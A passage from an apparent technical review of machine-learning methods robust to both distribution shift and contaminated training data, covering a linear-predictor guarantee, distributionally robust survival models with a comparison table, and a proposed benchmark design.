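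Their own method is for linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the input features. The loss must be convex and Lipschitz, meaning that it rises by at most $\zeta$ for each unit of change in $w \cdot x$. The losses used in logistic regression and support vector machines qualify, but squared error does not. The shift may move the inputs by an average distance of up to $\rho$, while the labels stay the same. As with other linear models under transport-based DRO, the worst-case loss is then the clean average loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

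$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w \cdot x, y)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w \rVert$$

The penalty does not depend on the data, so what remains is to minimise the clean average using contaminated examples.

To do this, Li and colleagues rewrite the loss so that the inputs enter the update of $w$ only through an average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i x_i$. The number $a_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ pushes on the prediction. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

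1. Estimate the average of the vectors $a_i x_i$ with a robust method, such as the filter described earlier, after adjusting each $a_i$ for its recent changes.
2. Adjust $w$ using this estimate and the penalty.
3. Update each $a_i$ from its own example, whether or not that example is contaminated.

The third step can use bad data safely because a bad example changes only its own $a_i$. At most a small share of the vectors are then wrong, and the robust average in the next round limits their effect. The Lipschitz condition keeps every $a_i$ within fixed limits. Without it, multiplying the inputs by the $a_i$ could give well-behaved clean data extreme values, which a robust average can't handle.

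If the clean inputs have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the final worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$O\big(\sigma\,\zeta\,\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $w^*$ is the best predictor. Four times as much contamination therefore doubles the bound, which does not otherwise depend on the number of features. The theorem holds under the strong contamination model and makes no assumption about the labels. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee for both problems that comes with an efficient algorithm.

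The theorem doesn't cover deep networks. A hospital could perhaps use it for a new last layer on top of a fixed network, since that layer is a linear predictor, but the bound would apply only to shifts in the network's features.

It also would not resolve the conflict over the five children. The bound covers small movements of the inputs, not a hospital where half of the patients are children. Covering that hospital would mean moving nearly half of the images from adult to child, so $\rho$ would have to be very large, and the penalty would then outweigh the data. The robust average may also discount the children, as the filter did with the four people from Turkey.

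### Survival models

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies both problems in models that predict how long patients will live. The usual loss for these models compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. Each patient's contribution to the loss therefore depends on the other patients, so DORO can't simply sort patients by loss.

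Kim and colleagues use two sets of weights instead. The first, $q'$, lowers the influence of suspected outliers, and the second, $q$, concentrates on the patients for whom the model does worst. With $n$ patients, the limits are

$$q'_i \le \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)n}, \qquad q_i \le \frac{q'_i}{\alpha}$$

With 1,000 patients, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, no patient can have a final weight above 1/95, so the weight is spread over at least 95 of them. Training adjusts $q$ to raise the loss and $q'$ to lower it, and then updates the model. For ordinary losses that add up over examples, the method is the same as DORO with CVaR.

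The researchers compared it with a standard model, one that resists only outliers, and one that uses only DRO. They altered the survival times of 2% of the training patients for the linear models and 5% for the neural ones. The table gives the worst group's C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Data and model | Standard | Outliers only | DRO only | Both |
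|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, linear | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| Breast cancer, neural | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| General population, linear | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| General population, neural | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.624 | 0.630 |

On the breast cancer data, the combined method clearly outperforms either part alone. On the general population data, it outperforms DRO by at most 0.006, which is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.03. Its predicted survival probabilities were also less accurate there. With linear models, the error score for these probabilities was 0.119, compared with 0.096 for the model that resists only outliers.

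Unlike Zhai and colleagues, Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, which makes the gains more relevant to a hospital that has no such labels. But they created the outliers by taking the patients at highest predicted risk and reversing the link between risk and survival time. Such patients are likely to have a high loss, so the test favours a method that relies on outliers having a high loss. The neural models were also tiny, with one hidden layer of two units. The combined method kept its lead on the breast cancer data with up to 16 units, but that is still far from a deep network.

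### What a decisive test would vary

A benchmark could settle much of this by varying contamination and shift independently. For example, it could test contamination rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% with a rare group that makes up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and use the same clean test set for every run. It should place the errors at random in some runs and within the rare group in others, and include both high-loss and low-loss poisoned examples.

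Experiments should test each method at every combination of contamination and shift, and compare it with ordinary training and with each of its two parts alone. The cases with no contamination or no shift would also test the two sanity checks of Li and colleagues experimentally, since a combined method should then do about as well as the one specialised for the remaining problem.

Worst-group accuracy would show whether the two faults make each other worse. Suppose it is 90% with neither fault, 85% with contamination alone and 75% with shift alone. If the losses added up, it would be 70% with both. A result of 55% would mean that the combination lowers accuracy by another 15 points. The benchmark should also report attack success where there is a backdoor, and the share of the rare group that each method discards or gives almost no weight.

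The organisers would have to give every method the same validation data and say whether its labels are clean and its groups are known. Noisy validation labels could favour the wrong model, and wrong training labels can make accuracy on the source data a misleading guide to accuracy under shift. If a method gets 500 clean images with group labels, the organisers should compare it with ordinary training that can use the same images, for example to fit a new last layer. Otherwise, the method could get credit for a gain that came from the extra labels.
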